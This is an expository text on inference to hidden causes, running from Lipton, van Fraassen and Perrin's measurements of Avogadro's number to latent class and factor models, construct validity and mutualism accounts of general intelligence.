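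Lipton (2000) developed the idea further in *Inference to the Best Explanation*. He allows scientists to infer the best of the competing explanations only if it is also good enough, and otherwise they should stay undecided. He also pointed out that these inferences are often circular in a harmless way. An astronomer explains a star's reddened light by saying that the star is moving away from us, and the reddened light may be her main reason for thinking so. This is acceptable because her hypothesis is about the star's motion and could be false even though the light is red.

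Lipton contrasts this with the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power". He calls an explanation likely if it is probably true, and lovely if it would give us a lot of understanding were it true. The dormative power explanation is likely but not lovely, because it is almost certainly true but tells us hardly anything. The same applies to the preoperational stage if the term only summarises the girl's answers.

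### Ranking the candidates

Lipton claims that scientists use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. Without this claim, his theory would amount to the trivial point that scientists infer what they consider likeliest. An explanation is lovelier if it covers more kinds of phenomena (scope), predicts them more exactly (precision), describes how the cause produces them (mechanism), or simplifies our picture of the world. Other philosophers add that it should fit well-established theories. These virtues can conflict, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. For example, Piaget's structures have wide scope, but a theory about how children understand repeated questions might describe a clearer mechanism for a single task.

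Lipton's most practical advice is to look for contrasts. In the 1840s, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why so many women at his hospital in Vienna died of childbed fever. People blamed epidemic influences in the district, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment. But almost all the cases were in one of the two maternity wards, so a cause common to both could not explain the difference. Semmelweis inferred that medical students, who came to that ward straight from autopsies, were infecting the women there. When he had the students disinfect their hands, the fever declined.

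The same method shows that a child's stage alone cannot explain why some children pass only the one-question version of the water task, because their stage is the same when they take the two-question version. Stage might still explain why a four-year-old fails a version that a seven-year-old passes.

The best available explanation may still be improbable. Suppose a psychologist thinks of three explanations and gives them probabilities of 25, 20 and 15 per cent, leaving 40 per cent for explanations she has not thought of. Her best candidate is three times as likely to be false as true. Adding detail can also make an explanation more informative but less probable. "The child lacks reversible operations because part of her brain has not matured" would tell us more than "the child lacks reversible operations", but it cannot be more probable, because it adds a claim that might be wrong.

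### Atoms before Perrin

Atoms are the usual test case for this kind of inference, because scientists disagreed about them for a century and then almost all agreed.

John Dalton proposed in 1808 that each chemical element consists of atoms with the same weight. This explained why elements combine in fixed proportions, and it predicted a further pattern. For every 12 grams of carbon, one of carbon's two common oxides contains 16 grams of oxygen and the other contains 32. We would expect this one-to-two ratio if the first oxide has one oxygen atom per carbon atom and the second has two. Experiments soon confirmed that other elements behave similarly.

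The Swedish chemist Jöns Jakob Berzelius argued that the chemistry of the day gave no grounds for assuming anything beyond the laws of proportion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism from the 17th to the 20th Century*. A chemist could read H₂O as a statement about combining weights without mentioning atoms. Dalton also had to guess a compound's formula to work out the relative weights of its atoms. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen, so an oxygen atom weighs about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and about 16 times as much if it is H₂O. Dalton assumed the simplest formula, HO, which was wrong.

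Chemists made great progress over the next fifty years using formulas that they could interpret either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the kinetic theory of gases, which James Clerk Maxwell developed from 1859, as the first atomic theory with support independent of the phenomena it was meant to explain. The theory holds that a gas consists of molecules that move at random and collide. Maxwell derived the surprising result that a gas resists flow just as much when it is thin as when it is dense, and experiments confirmed it. But the theory gave the wrong values for how much heat some gases absorb. It also implied that the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out a spontaneous flow of heat from cold to hot, is overwhelmingly probable rather than certain.

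By the end of the nineteenth century, most physicists and chemists used atoms, though many regarded them only as a working hypothesis. The editorial commentary in the Einstein Papers describes two kinds of opponent. Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist, thought that energy was the fundamental concept of science and atoms were unnecessary. Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist, was hostile to any entity that the senses could not detect, but he accepted that atoms might be useful for teaching or for suggesting experiments. Their objections to atomism were scientific as well as philosophical. Thermodynamics, unlike atomism, could predict which way a chemical reaction would go, and it required no assumptions about what matter is made of.

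### Perrin's thirteen values

The French physicist Jean Perrin (1870–1942) changed most of the remaining minds. From 1908 he studied Brownian motion, the irregular movement of tiny grains in a liquid. If molecules exist, he reasoned, they must be knocking the grains about, and the grains should behave like very large molecules themselves. Air gets thinner with height because its molecules are always moving while gravity pulls them down. Grains in water should get sparser with height in the same way:

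n(h) = n(0) · e^(−Nmgh/RT)

Here n(h) is the number of grains per unit volume at height h, m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in, for example, two grams of hydrogen. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he could calculate N from the other values.

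In his *Award ceremony speech* (1926), C. W. Oseen of the Nobel committee reported that Perrin spent months working on a kilogram of gamboge, a yellow plant resin, to get a few tenths of a gram of grains of the right size. Perrin then counted the grains at different heights under a microscope. Without the kinetic theory, one might have expected all the grains to sink to the bottom, which would make N infinite, or to spread out evenly, which would make it zero. Perrin's value for N was 68.2 × 10²², close to earlier estimates from the behaviour of gases.

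Einstein had meanwhile shown how to calculate N from the distance that a grain wanders in a given time and from how much it rotates. Perrin measured both and got 68.8 × 10²² and 65 × 10²². Other methods did not involve grains at all. A gram of radium emits 3.4 × 10¹⁰ alpha particles a second, each from the decay of one atom, so 226.5 grams (the amount that contains N atoms) emit 226.5 times as many. Since a fraction 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹ of any sample decays each second,

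N = (226.5 × 3.4 × 10¹⁰) / (1.09 × 10⁻¹¹) ≈ 71 × 10²²

Near the end of *Atoms*, which he published in French in 1913, Perrin listed thirteen values:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²² |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 62 |
| Brownian motion (height, displacement, rotation, diffusion) | 68.3, 68.8, 65, 69 |
| Scattering of light (by fluids near their critical point, by the sky) | 75, 60 (?) |
| Spectrum of a black body | 64 |
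| Electric charge on small spheres in a gas | 68 |
| Radioactivity (charge, helium produced, radium lost, energy) | 62.5, 64, 71, 60 |

Perrin thought the agreement gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty". If there were no molecules, it would be hard to explain why results based on the decay of radium and the height of resin grains in water should agree.

Some of this agreement is better evidence than the rest. The modern value of Avogadro's number is 60.2 × 10²², so Perrin's four values from Brownian motion were between 8 and 15 per cent too high. These experiments used similar grains and some of the same assumptions, so they could share an error. The values from radioactivity and the black-body spectrum matter more, because a mistake about resin grains could not have affected them.

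Perrin also considered whether scientists could now do without molecules. Thirteen equations contain Avogadro's number, N, and eliminating it leaves twelve that contain only observable quantities. One of them uses the brightness of a furnace's yellow light to predict how fast grains will spread through water. Hempel's dilemma later seemed to support this kind of replacement. Perrin compared stating the laws only in this form to cutting a plant's roots. He thought it would be a mistake because nobody could have found the laws without the idea of molecules.

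Ostwald conceded in 1909 that scientists now had experimental proof that matter is grainy (quoted in Guttmann 2009, *Subjectivism and the Ergodic Approach*). He credited both J. J. Thomson's work on counting gas ions and Perrin's on Brownian motion. Mach was still calling kinetic theory "hypothetical-fictive physics" in 1910, and according to the Einstein Papers, historians disagree about whether he ever accepted atoms.

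### Genes, phlogiston and caloric

The gene followed a similar course over a shorter period. Gregor Mendel crossed round and wrinkled peas, and in the second generation he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of nearly three to one. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two hereditary factors for seed shape and passes on one at random. At first, these factors explained little beyond the ratios. Wilhelm Johannsen, who coined the word "gene" in 1909, wanted the word to imply no hypothesis about what genes were.

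In 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used fruit flies to show that genes behave as if they lie along a line. Some traits are usually inherited together, and he used how often two traits separate to measure the distance between their genes. White eyes and vermilion eyes separated in about 30 per cent of cases, and vermilion eyes and miniature wings in 3 per cent. White eyes and miniature wings should then separate in about 33 per cent, and they did so in about 34. In 1916 Calvin Bridges saw under a microscope that certain flies with abnormal inheritance also had an abnormal set of sex chromosomes. His observation was an independent measurement, made decades before anyone knew that genes are made of DNA.

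But scientists have also inferred hidden causes that do not exist. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. This explained why a candle goes out in a closed jar (the air can hold no more phlogiston) and why heating a metal ore with charcoal produces metal (the charcoal supplies phlogiston). Joseph Priestley even used the theory to make a successful prediction. He thought that hydrogen was phlogiston, so he expected heated red lead to absorb it and turn into lead, which it did. In the modern explanation, the hydrogen combined with oxygen from the red lead to form water.

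Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid that made things hot. Its particles repelled one another, which explained why bodies expand when heated. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was about 15 per cent too low. Antoine Lavoisier and Laplace measured how much caloric a body gave off by weighing the ice it melted. The theory got into difficulties when Count Rumford bored cannon with a blunt drill in the 1790s. A fluid stored in the metal should eventually run out, but the heat kept coming as long as the horses turned the drill.

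The phlogiston and caloric theories both explained many phenomena and led to correct predictions, so these successes are not enough to justify belief. Different ways of working out phlogiston's weight gave contradictory results, because charcoal gets lighter when it burns and metals get heavier. Some chemists responded by giving phlogiston negative weight. Different ways of measuring atoms, by contrast, later agreed. Caloric is a more worrying case for psychologists because its proponents measured heat well. Scientists kept those measurements, but the measurements did not show that heat is a fluid. Similarly, a reliable test of conservation would not show that children have Piaget's operations.

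### Belief before measurement

These cases give good support for working with a hidden cause before anyone can measure it, but much less for believing in it that early. If chemists had banned atoms in 1810, they might never have looked for the evidence that Perrin found. But at that time, atoms added little to what chemists could already do with the laws of proportion, and someone who believed in every hidden cause with that much support would also have believed in caloric. Perrin himself wrote that scepticism about atoms had long been legitimate and probably useful.

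Belief in atoms could be justified before 1908. The evidence had been building up since the 1860s, and several rough estimates of molecular size already agreed surprisingly well. A physicist in 1890 could reasonably have thought that atoms were probably real, or have waited for more evidence. Similarly, it is reasonable to accept a hypothetical construct provisionally if the theorist has explained how it might later be confirmed.

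### Explanations nobody has thought of

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks that inference to the best explanation fails even as a general rule. Scientists can only choose among the explanations they have thought of, and the winner may be "the best of a bad lot". *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) sets out the argument. Even if the best of all possible explanations is usually true, we need a further premise before we can believe the best one we have thought of, namely that the true explanation is probably among those we have considered. Van Fraassen sees no reason to think that humans are especially good at thinking of the true explanation.

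Lipton's requirement that an explanation be good enough helps only a little, because caloric seemed good enough to Laplace. Lipton had another reply to van Fraassen, whose argument allows that scientists can rank explanations reliably. Scientists rank explanations using background theories, about instruments or chemical reactions for instance, and the ranking is reliable only if those theories are roughly true. So scientists must already have thought of some roughly true theories. This reply defends physics better than it defends developmental psychology, where the background theories are in dispute.

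Evidence can also exclude explanations that nobody has thought of. Perrin found that neighbouring grains move independently. This rules out currents in the liquid and any other cause that acts on a scale larger than the grains, since all such causes would push neighbours in the same direction.

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford supports van Fraassen's worry with evidence from the history of science. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported equally well, including theories that later scientists accepted. In one of his examples, Charles Darwin supposed that every part of the body sends tiny particles to the reproductive organs, so that the parent's body produces the material from which the child grows. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because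 both grew from the same inherited material. If Darwin could miss a hidden common cause, scientists today are probably missing some too.

Sherrilyn Roush has argued that atoms are an exception, because Perrin's evidence tested the hypothesis of random molecular motion against all its alternatives at once. Stanford rejects this. Roush seems right that the evidence for random motion was unusually thorough, but it revealed little about the internal structure of molecules, and physicists soon had to revise their ideas about that structure. Stanford's argument is more threatening to psychology, because psychologists have seldom ruled out a whole class of explanations. New explanations of the water task, for example, kept appearing for decades after Piaget's experiments.

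Van Fraassen's other objection would apply even if our list of explanations were complete. He holds that science requires us to believe only that a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is true. Unlike the operationists, he thinks statements about electrons mean what they appear to mean and are true or false, but he sees no need to believe them. Lipton replies that empirical adequacy explains a theory's success poorly, because it comes close to saying that the predictions are true because they are true. Van Fraassen can answer that he never promised such an explanation.

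In *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (2008), van Fraassen complains that realists have distorted the story of the atom. On his account, Perrin's achievement was to find ways of measuring quantities that had previously appeared only in the theory, and to show that the results agreed as the theory required. He and the realists disagree about whether we should believe in molecules, but they agree that a good theory needs measurements like Perrin's. A psychologist who has only one test for a stage satisfies neither side, because there is no second measurement to check it against.

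### Changing the hidden cause

Ian Hacking thought philosophers had paid too much attention to explanation and too little to experiments. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), he described physicists looking for fractional electric charges on a tiny ball of niobium. To change the charge on the ball, they sprayed it with electrons or positrons. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". He argued that the physicists were using electrons as tools to study something else, and that they could build the equipment only because they knew in detail what electrons do.

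Being able to use an entity to produce effects is a good reason to believe in it, but not a perfect test. Priestley could have claimed to be using phlogiston when he turned red lead into lead. To exclude such cases, Hacking would need to require that experimenters can use the entity regularly and for many purposes. His criterion also gives no help with things too far away to manipulate, such as stars.

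Markus Eronen's *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (2020) explains why psychologists can rarely meet a standard like this. To show that X causes Y, an experimenter should change X without changing Y by any other route. Psychological interventions tend to be "fat-handed", meaning they change several things at once. Suppose a psychologist teaches the girl that she can undo the pouring by pouring the water back. If the girl then passes the water task, she may have acquired a reversible operation. But the lesson may also have drawn her attention away from the height of the water, or shown her which answer the adult wants.

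A physicist with this problem would measure each of these things separately, but the psychologist usually has no good separate measures of the girl's attention, her operations and her idea of what the adult wants. Eronen adds that psychological experiments mostly establish average effects in groups, which may not hold for any particular person. He suggests, among other things, that psychologists put more effort into finding robust patterns, even where they cannot yet say what causes them. His argument shows that one of the best kinds of evidence for electrons is hard to get for stages, but it does not show that hidden psychological causes are unreal.

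### Haig's abductive method

The New Zealand psychologist Brian Haig has tried to turn inference to the best explanation into a working method for psychology, most fully in *Investigating the Psychological World* (2014). In his method, researchers look for a cause only after they have established a phenomenon. Haig distinguishes phenomena, such as the fact that four-year-olds in many laboratories fail the water task, from data, such as one child's answers.

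One way to generate a hypothesis is factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a small number of unobserved factors that could account for the correlations among many test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a general ability was partly responsible. Haig treats this reasoning as a case of Peirce's abduction. The correlations would not be surprising if the children's marks had a common cause, so there is reason to suspect that the marks have one.

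At this point the researcher has a hypothesis that some common cause exists, and knows almost nothing else about it. Haig thinks the hypothesis is worth having because it gives research a direction, but that psychologists too often stop there. He thinks they should next model how the cause works, often by analogy with something they understand better, and then compare the developed theory with its rivals. For this comparison he uses Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, under which a theory is better if it explains more facts with fewer assumptions and resembles successful explanations elsewhere.

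In Haig's method, researchers draw Peirce's modest conclusion at the beginning of research and Harman's stronger one at the end. This would stop psychologists from treating a factor as a discovery as soon as factor analysis produces it. Van Fraassen's difficulty remains, because the final comparison still includes only the theories that someone has developed. Haig also relies heavily on the assumption that correlated scores have a common cause, when they might instead influence one another.

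### When the inference is strong

The case for a hidden cause is strongest when methods that could not share an error give the same answer. The water, clay and number tasks do not meet this standard well, because in each of them an adult changes something and then asks the child a question about it. If children find that situation confusing, they may fail all three tasks for the same reason. A measurement without questions would add more evidence than a fourth conservation task, just as radium added more than another experiment with grains would have.

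Agreement is also stronger evidence when the methods could easily have disagreed. Perrin's calculation could have given any number from zero to infinity, but if two tasks can each only be passed or failed, many children will get the same result on both by chance. If a stage theory predicts only that older children do better than younger ones, its success is weak evidence, because almost every rival predicts that too. A prediction of which tasks a child would master together, and how quickly, would be riskier, more like Perrin's.

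Alternative explanations matter as much as the preferred one. A psychologist should look for results that would be surprising if the child had merely misunderstood the question, however the child had misunderstood it. She should also be able to describe what the hidden stage does in enough detail that someone could try to change it or detect it in another way. If she cannot yet do both, she can still use the stage as a working hypothesis, as chemists used atoms in 1850, but she should not tell parents that it is the reason for their child's mistakes.

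## What do statistical models of latent variables assume, and what can they show?

A latent variable model uses an unobserved variable to account for the associations among observed responses. The oldest kind is the factor model, which Spearman introduced in 1904 and Haig uses to generate hypotheses. Its latent variable is continuous, so people differ only in degree. In a latent class model, which the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld developed around 1950, people belong to distinct unobserved groups called latent classes, which are the statistical counterpart of stages. With either model, a psychologist can turn a vague claim about a hidden cause into exact predictions about test scores.

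### Local independence

Both models assume local independence, which means that responses are unrelated among people who have the same value of the latent variable. If θ is the latent variable and X₁, …, Xₙ are the responses, then

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | θ) = P(X₁ | θ) × … × P(Xₙ | θ)

For example, primary-school children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of exactly the same age, the association should disappear. A stage theorist can explain results on conservation tasks in the same way. Children who pass the water task tend to pass the clay task, and if this is only because of their stage, the two results should be unrelated among children in the same stage.

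Suppose that half of all children are in the concrete operational stage and pass any conservation task with probability 0.9, since they sometimes lose concentration. The other half are preoperational and pass with probability 0.1, by luck. The proportion who pass any one task is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

By local independence, we can multiply the probabilities within each group, so the proportion who pass two given tasks is

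0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41

If the tasks were unrelated, only 25 per cent of children (0.5 × 0.5) would pass both, rather than 41 per cent. The proportion who pass three is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365, so a child who has passed two tasks passes a third with probability 0.365/0.41, or about 0.89. This is close to the concrete operational group's 0.9 because such a child is almost certainly in that group (the probability is 0.405/0.41, or 0.99).

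This last figure is a risky prediction. Suppose a psychologist assigns children to stages using the water and clay tasks and then gives them the number task. If the tasks were unrelated, half of the children who passed the first two would pass the third. Even if we know that 50 per cent of children pass each task and 41 per cent pass each pair, that share could be anywhere from 78 to 100 per cent. If it were 80 per cent, the two-group model would be wrong. The explanation is not circular, because it predicts performance on a task that the psychologist did not use to assign the stages.

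The prediction of 0.89 depends on local independence and on two further assumptions, that there are only two groups and that the third task is as hard as the others. Local independence alone would not give this prediction, because we could group the children by their exact pattern of passes and failures. Answers would then not vary within a group, so local independence would hold trivially. Suppes and Zanotti proved in 1981 that three pass-or-fail responses always have some latent variable that makes them locally independent, provided they have a joint distribution, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) note in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*.

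### A continuum with the same correlations

Psychologists usually summarise test results as correlations. In the example, the covariance between any two tasks is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The variance of each task is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correlation is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

Now suppose that there are no groups, only a continuous ability. In a factor model with standardised scores, a person's score on task i is

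xᵢ = λᵢθ + eᵢ

where θ is the ability, λᵢ is the task's loading (how strongly the score depends on the ability) and eᵢ is an error unrelated to the errors on other tasks. The correlation between tasks i and j is then λᵢλⱼ. If every loading is 0.8, every correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, exactly as before. A psychologist who has only the correlations cannot tell whether the children fall into two stages or vary smoothly.

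The match arises because membership of the concrete operational group in the two-group example correlates 0.8 with success on each task, so it plays the same role in the calculation as the factor. The statistician David Bartholomew showed in 1987 that the covariances implied by a model with K classes have the same structure as those implied by a model with K − 1 factors. We can picture each class as a point whose coordinates are its average scores. Two points lie on a line, three lie on a plane, and K points need at most K − 1 dimensions.

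Molenaar and von Eye (1994) illustrated in *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* that if a population consists of six classes, a factor analysis of a reasonably large sample will probably find five factors that fit well. Borsboom and colleagues apply this to the Big Five, the five dimensions along which many psychologists believe personality varies. A model with six types of person would fit the covariances equally well.

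The equivalence has limits. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) compares the two models when researchers fit them to people's full scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the data most probable. If a single normally distributed factor produced the scores, the best-fitting two-class model reproduces the variances but underestimates the covariances.

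### Telling stages from a continuum

To tell stages from a continuum, we need to look at three or more tasks together. Suppose that conservation ability has a bell-shaped distribution, and that a child passes a task if her ability plus some luck exceeds a cut-off. We can set the cut-off and the amount of luck so that 50 per cent of children pass each task and 41 per cent pass both tasks in any pair. This gives the following predictions.

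| Result | Unrelated tasks | Two groups | Bell-shaped continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes two given tasks | 25% | 41% | 41% |
| Passes a third after passing two | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| Passes a fourth after passing three | 50% | 90% | 92% |
| Passes exactly five of ten | 25% | 0.15% | 4% |

The third task does not help distinguish the two hypotheses. A result of 89 per cent would be good evidence that the tasks have something in common, but no evidence that what they share is a stage. A fourth task distinguishes the hypotheses slightly, and ten tasks distinguish them well. If children fall into two groups, nearly all of them pass most of the ten tasks or hardly any, which leaves a gap in the middle of the scores. If they lie on a continuum, about one child in 24 passes exactly half. An experiment would have to show whether real children's scores have that gap.

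Real groups may differ much less than these. Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, simulated people from two classes, with about 200 people in each and ten scores per person. They compared class and factor models using the Bayesian information criterion, which combines a model's fit with a penalty for each extra parameter. When the classes were 1.5 standard deviations apart on all ten scores combined, the criterion selected the correct model for none of the 100 data sets. When they were three standard deviations apart, it selected the correct model for 97 per cent.

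Lubke and Neale thought a researcher could still avoid the mistake in the first case by noticing that the supposed factor explained little of the variation in the scores. This check is not reliable, because a real factor with weak effects would also explain little of the variation.

They also simulated people who differed only along a continuum. The criterion selected the correct model for 93 per cent of these data sets when factor models were among the options. If they had considered only class models, they would have found three classes in a population that had none. Other researchers had shown that an unusual distribution of scores within a class can also produce spurious classes. A psychologist who wants evidence of stages should therefore fit a continuous model too.

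### Construct validity

Suppose that ten tasks do reveal two classes. The psychologist still needs a reason to call one of them "concrete operational", because the children in it might simply be better at understanding why adults repeat questions. This is a problem of construct validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of how evidence can support reading a test score as a measure of the construct it is named after. (This is the same Meehl who had helped to separate hypothetical constructs from intervening variables seven years earlier.)

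An employer can check an aptitude test against how well people later do the job. No such criterion exists for anxiety or intelligence, so Cronbach and Meehl thought psychologists had to draw on many kinds of evidence. In their example, scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends, and 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks disrupt their thinking. X hardly correlates with the students' social class or career aims, as it probably would if it measured ambition. Together, these results make anxiety the better interpretation.

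The correlations support the interpretation only because psychologists already have some theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs with one another and with observable things. At least some of the laws must involve observable things. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so psychologists learn what anxiety is by discovering more laws about it.

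Two procedures can measure the same thing if the network ties them to the same construct, even if nobody can compare them directly. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of the air in a room, although no single thermometer works for both. Bridgman would have counted these as two concepts. The network also explains how a test can become better than the standard psychologists first used to check it. Alfred Binet's intelligence test gained acceptance because its results agreed with teachers' judgements. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, psychologists would look for what had misled the teachers.

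Part of a score may have nothing to do with the construct. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of spatial ability whose scores partly reflected a tendency to mark many figures as similar. The AI models that Luo and colleagues tested had a similar tendency to answer "the same". Researchers can sometimes estimate the size of the irrelevant part. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16 per cent, of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores has nothing to do with creativity.

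When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. If many eight-year-olds conserve mass but not weight, a psychologist could blame the weight task or change the theory to allow for horizontal décalage. Cronbach and Meehl permit such changes only if the psychologist then tests the new theory on new data, because otherwise she could defend any construct against any result.

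### Do the models require real latent variables?

Cronbach and Meehl did not insist that factors exist. A psychologist could treat them as "real dimensions" of personality, which would require a lot of evidence, or as a convenient way of describing behaviour. On the second view, the best factors are the ones that support the most inferences in the most direct way. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this view does not fit how psychologists use latent variable models.

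An operationist says that the latent variable is only a weighted sum of the test scores, so every set of questions defines its own variable. A test of questions a and b measures one thing, and a test of b and c measures another, so the operationist cannot say that a, b and c all measure the same thing. Yet psychologists assume that different questions measure the same thing whenever they give them to different people and compare the results on one scale.

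Their next argument is that psychologists, by choosing a factor model, treat ability as something that existed before the test and affected the answers. In a factor model, the scores depend on the latent variable. Psychologists could have chosen a model in which the latent variable depends on the measurements, as social scientists often do for socioeconomic status. A pay rise increases someone's status, but an increase in status does not cause the pay rise. This second kind of model would suit conservation ability better if that ability were just a summary of the tasks a child has passed.

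Their third argument is that the idea of error assumes a true value. Suppose John scores higher than Jane on an intelligence test, and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. The theory behind the test lets the psychologist calculate how likely this conclusion is to be wrong. But the conclusion can only be wrong if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. Similarly, it makes little sense to estimate a loading of 0.8 if there is no true value to estimate.

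Constructivists, who hold that latent variables are products of the human mind, can reply with van Fraassen that a model needs only to fit the observable responses. Borsboom and colleagues object that a model with one latent variable may fit the responses as well as a model with two correlated ones. If "true" only meant "fits the responses", assuming that either model was true would amount to assuming the other. We could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one. They admit that this need not trouble someone who never believed in the variables, but they think the position would take ingenuity to defend.

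The constructivist can answer more simply that the estimate of 0.8 is what the loading would be if the model were true, and that she has no opinion on whether it is. She takes the model literally without believing it, as van Fraassen does with theories about electrons.

Borsboom and colleagues say that researchers may assume a latent variable exists, just as they assume their sample is random. But they insist that a model's fit does not prove that the variable exists. If people toss several coins and a psychologist scores each toss as the answer to a question, the results fit a standard model of ability perfectly, although nobody has an ability to toss heads. Their argument works well against operationists, but it gives constructivists no reason to believe in any particular latent variable.

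A pragmatist can reply that useful predictions are enough. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a pragmatist then has no good reason to use a factor model, because someone who wants only to predict school grades could choose whatever weights predict them best. This seems right for a single purpose. But a psychologist may want one score for many purposes, including some she has not thought of yet, and a factor model may be a convenient way to get one. That convenience would not justify saying that the factor caused the answers.

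### Differences between people and causes within them

Borsboom and colleagues argue that the usual latent variable models can explain why people differ from one another but not how any one person produces an answer, because the data come from many people who each took the test once. Even if intelligence is real and the model is correct, the model therefore can't support the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers on an intelligence test.

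The worked example has the same ambiguity. In it, preoperational children pass a task with probability 0.1, which could mean that every such child has a 10 per cent chance of passing on any given day, or that one child in ten always passes and the rest always fail. Both would give the same results if each child took the task only once. To distinguish them directly, a psychologist would have to give a child the same task many times and erase the child's memory after each attempt.

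Borsboom and colleagues imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, keeps them in working memory, tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. In this account, general intelligence plays no role at any step. The term might be shorthand for the whole process, but other people may get the same answer by a different process, and two equally intelligent people may fail for different reasons.

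Peter Molenaar and colleagues used a simulation to show that a model can fit the differences between people without describing how each person varies over time. They gave simulated people different internal structures, so that one person's scores varied over time along one dimension, another's along two, and so on. A model with one or two factors fitted everyone's scores at a single moment extremely well, although it was wrong for most of the people in the sample.

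Piaget made a claim about how each child changes, so finding two classes among children tested on the same day would not establish his stage theory. Each child might improve gradually, one task at a time, but so quickly that few were in the middle range on the day of the test. To see whether a child changes all at once, psychologists have to test the same child repeatedly. Researchers who study stable traits are at a disadvantage here, because a trait that never changes cannot explain any change within a person.

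### Correlation without a common cause

Test scores could also correlate without any common cause. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson thought that the correlations behind Spearman's general ability, now called *g*, could arise even if the mind consisted of very many small, independent elements, which he called bonds. In his model, each test uses many bonds, and two tests correlate because they use some of the same ones.

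If each test score is the sum of a random 64 per cent of the bonds, all weighted equally, two tests will share about 41 per cent of all the bonds (0.64 × 0.64). Their correlation is the number of bonds they share divided by the number each test uses, which is 0.41/0.64, or 0.64. Two groups of children or a single factor would give the same correlation, although Thomson's bonds have nothing in common with one another.

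In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) list three objections to Thomson's theory. First, some very narrow tests are closely related to *g*, although they should use few bonds. Second, some tests that seem to have nothing in common correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, although it should affect every test that uses the damaged bonds. Thomson could answer the first two objections by saying that we cannot tell which bonds a test uses just by looking at the test, but this would make his theory very hard to test.

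Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which mental abilities help one another grow. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, which help her use her memory more efficiently. They compare the mind to a lake, where clear water may help the plants and the plants may help the fish. Biologists therefore do not need a general lake factor to explain why some lakes have clearer water, more fish and more kinds of plants than others.

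They adapted an equation that biologists use for species that benefit one another:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢ/Kᵢ) · Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach on its own, which may depend on the person's biology. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. The first part of the equation gives growth that is rapid at first and then levels off. The second part adds the help. When growth stops, dxᵢ/dt is zero, and so

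xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were uncorrelated, so someone with a high limit for memory was no more likely than anyone else to have a high limit for language. When the abilities did not affect one another, the final scores were uncorrelated too. When each ability helped all the others slightly (every Mᵢⱼ was 0.05), the correlations were about 0.5, and a single-factor model fitted the scores well.

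With these values, the equation gives an average ability of 12 instead of 3. If we raise one person's limit for memory by 1, her memory ends up about 1.14 higher and each of her 15 other abilities about 0.19 higher. Because a higher limit for any one ability raises all the others, people who score well on one test tend to score well on the rest. Two people can have the same average score, one because of a high limit for memory and the other because of a high limit for language.

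In another simulation, the abilities did not affect each other's growth, but their limits were correlated, as they would be if the abilities had a common cause. The correlations between abilities were again about 0.5, and a single factor again fitted well. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that in the simplest case the mutualism model and the one-factor model imply exactly the same covariances. Psychologists therefore cannot infer a common cause just because a one-factor model fits.

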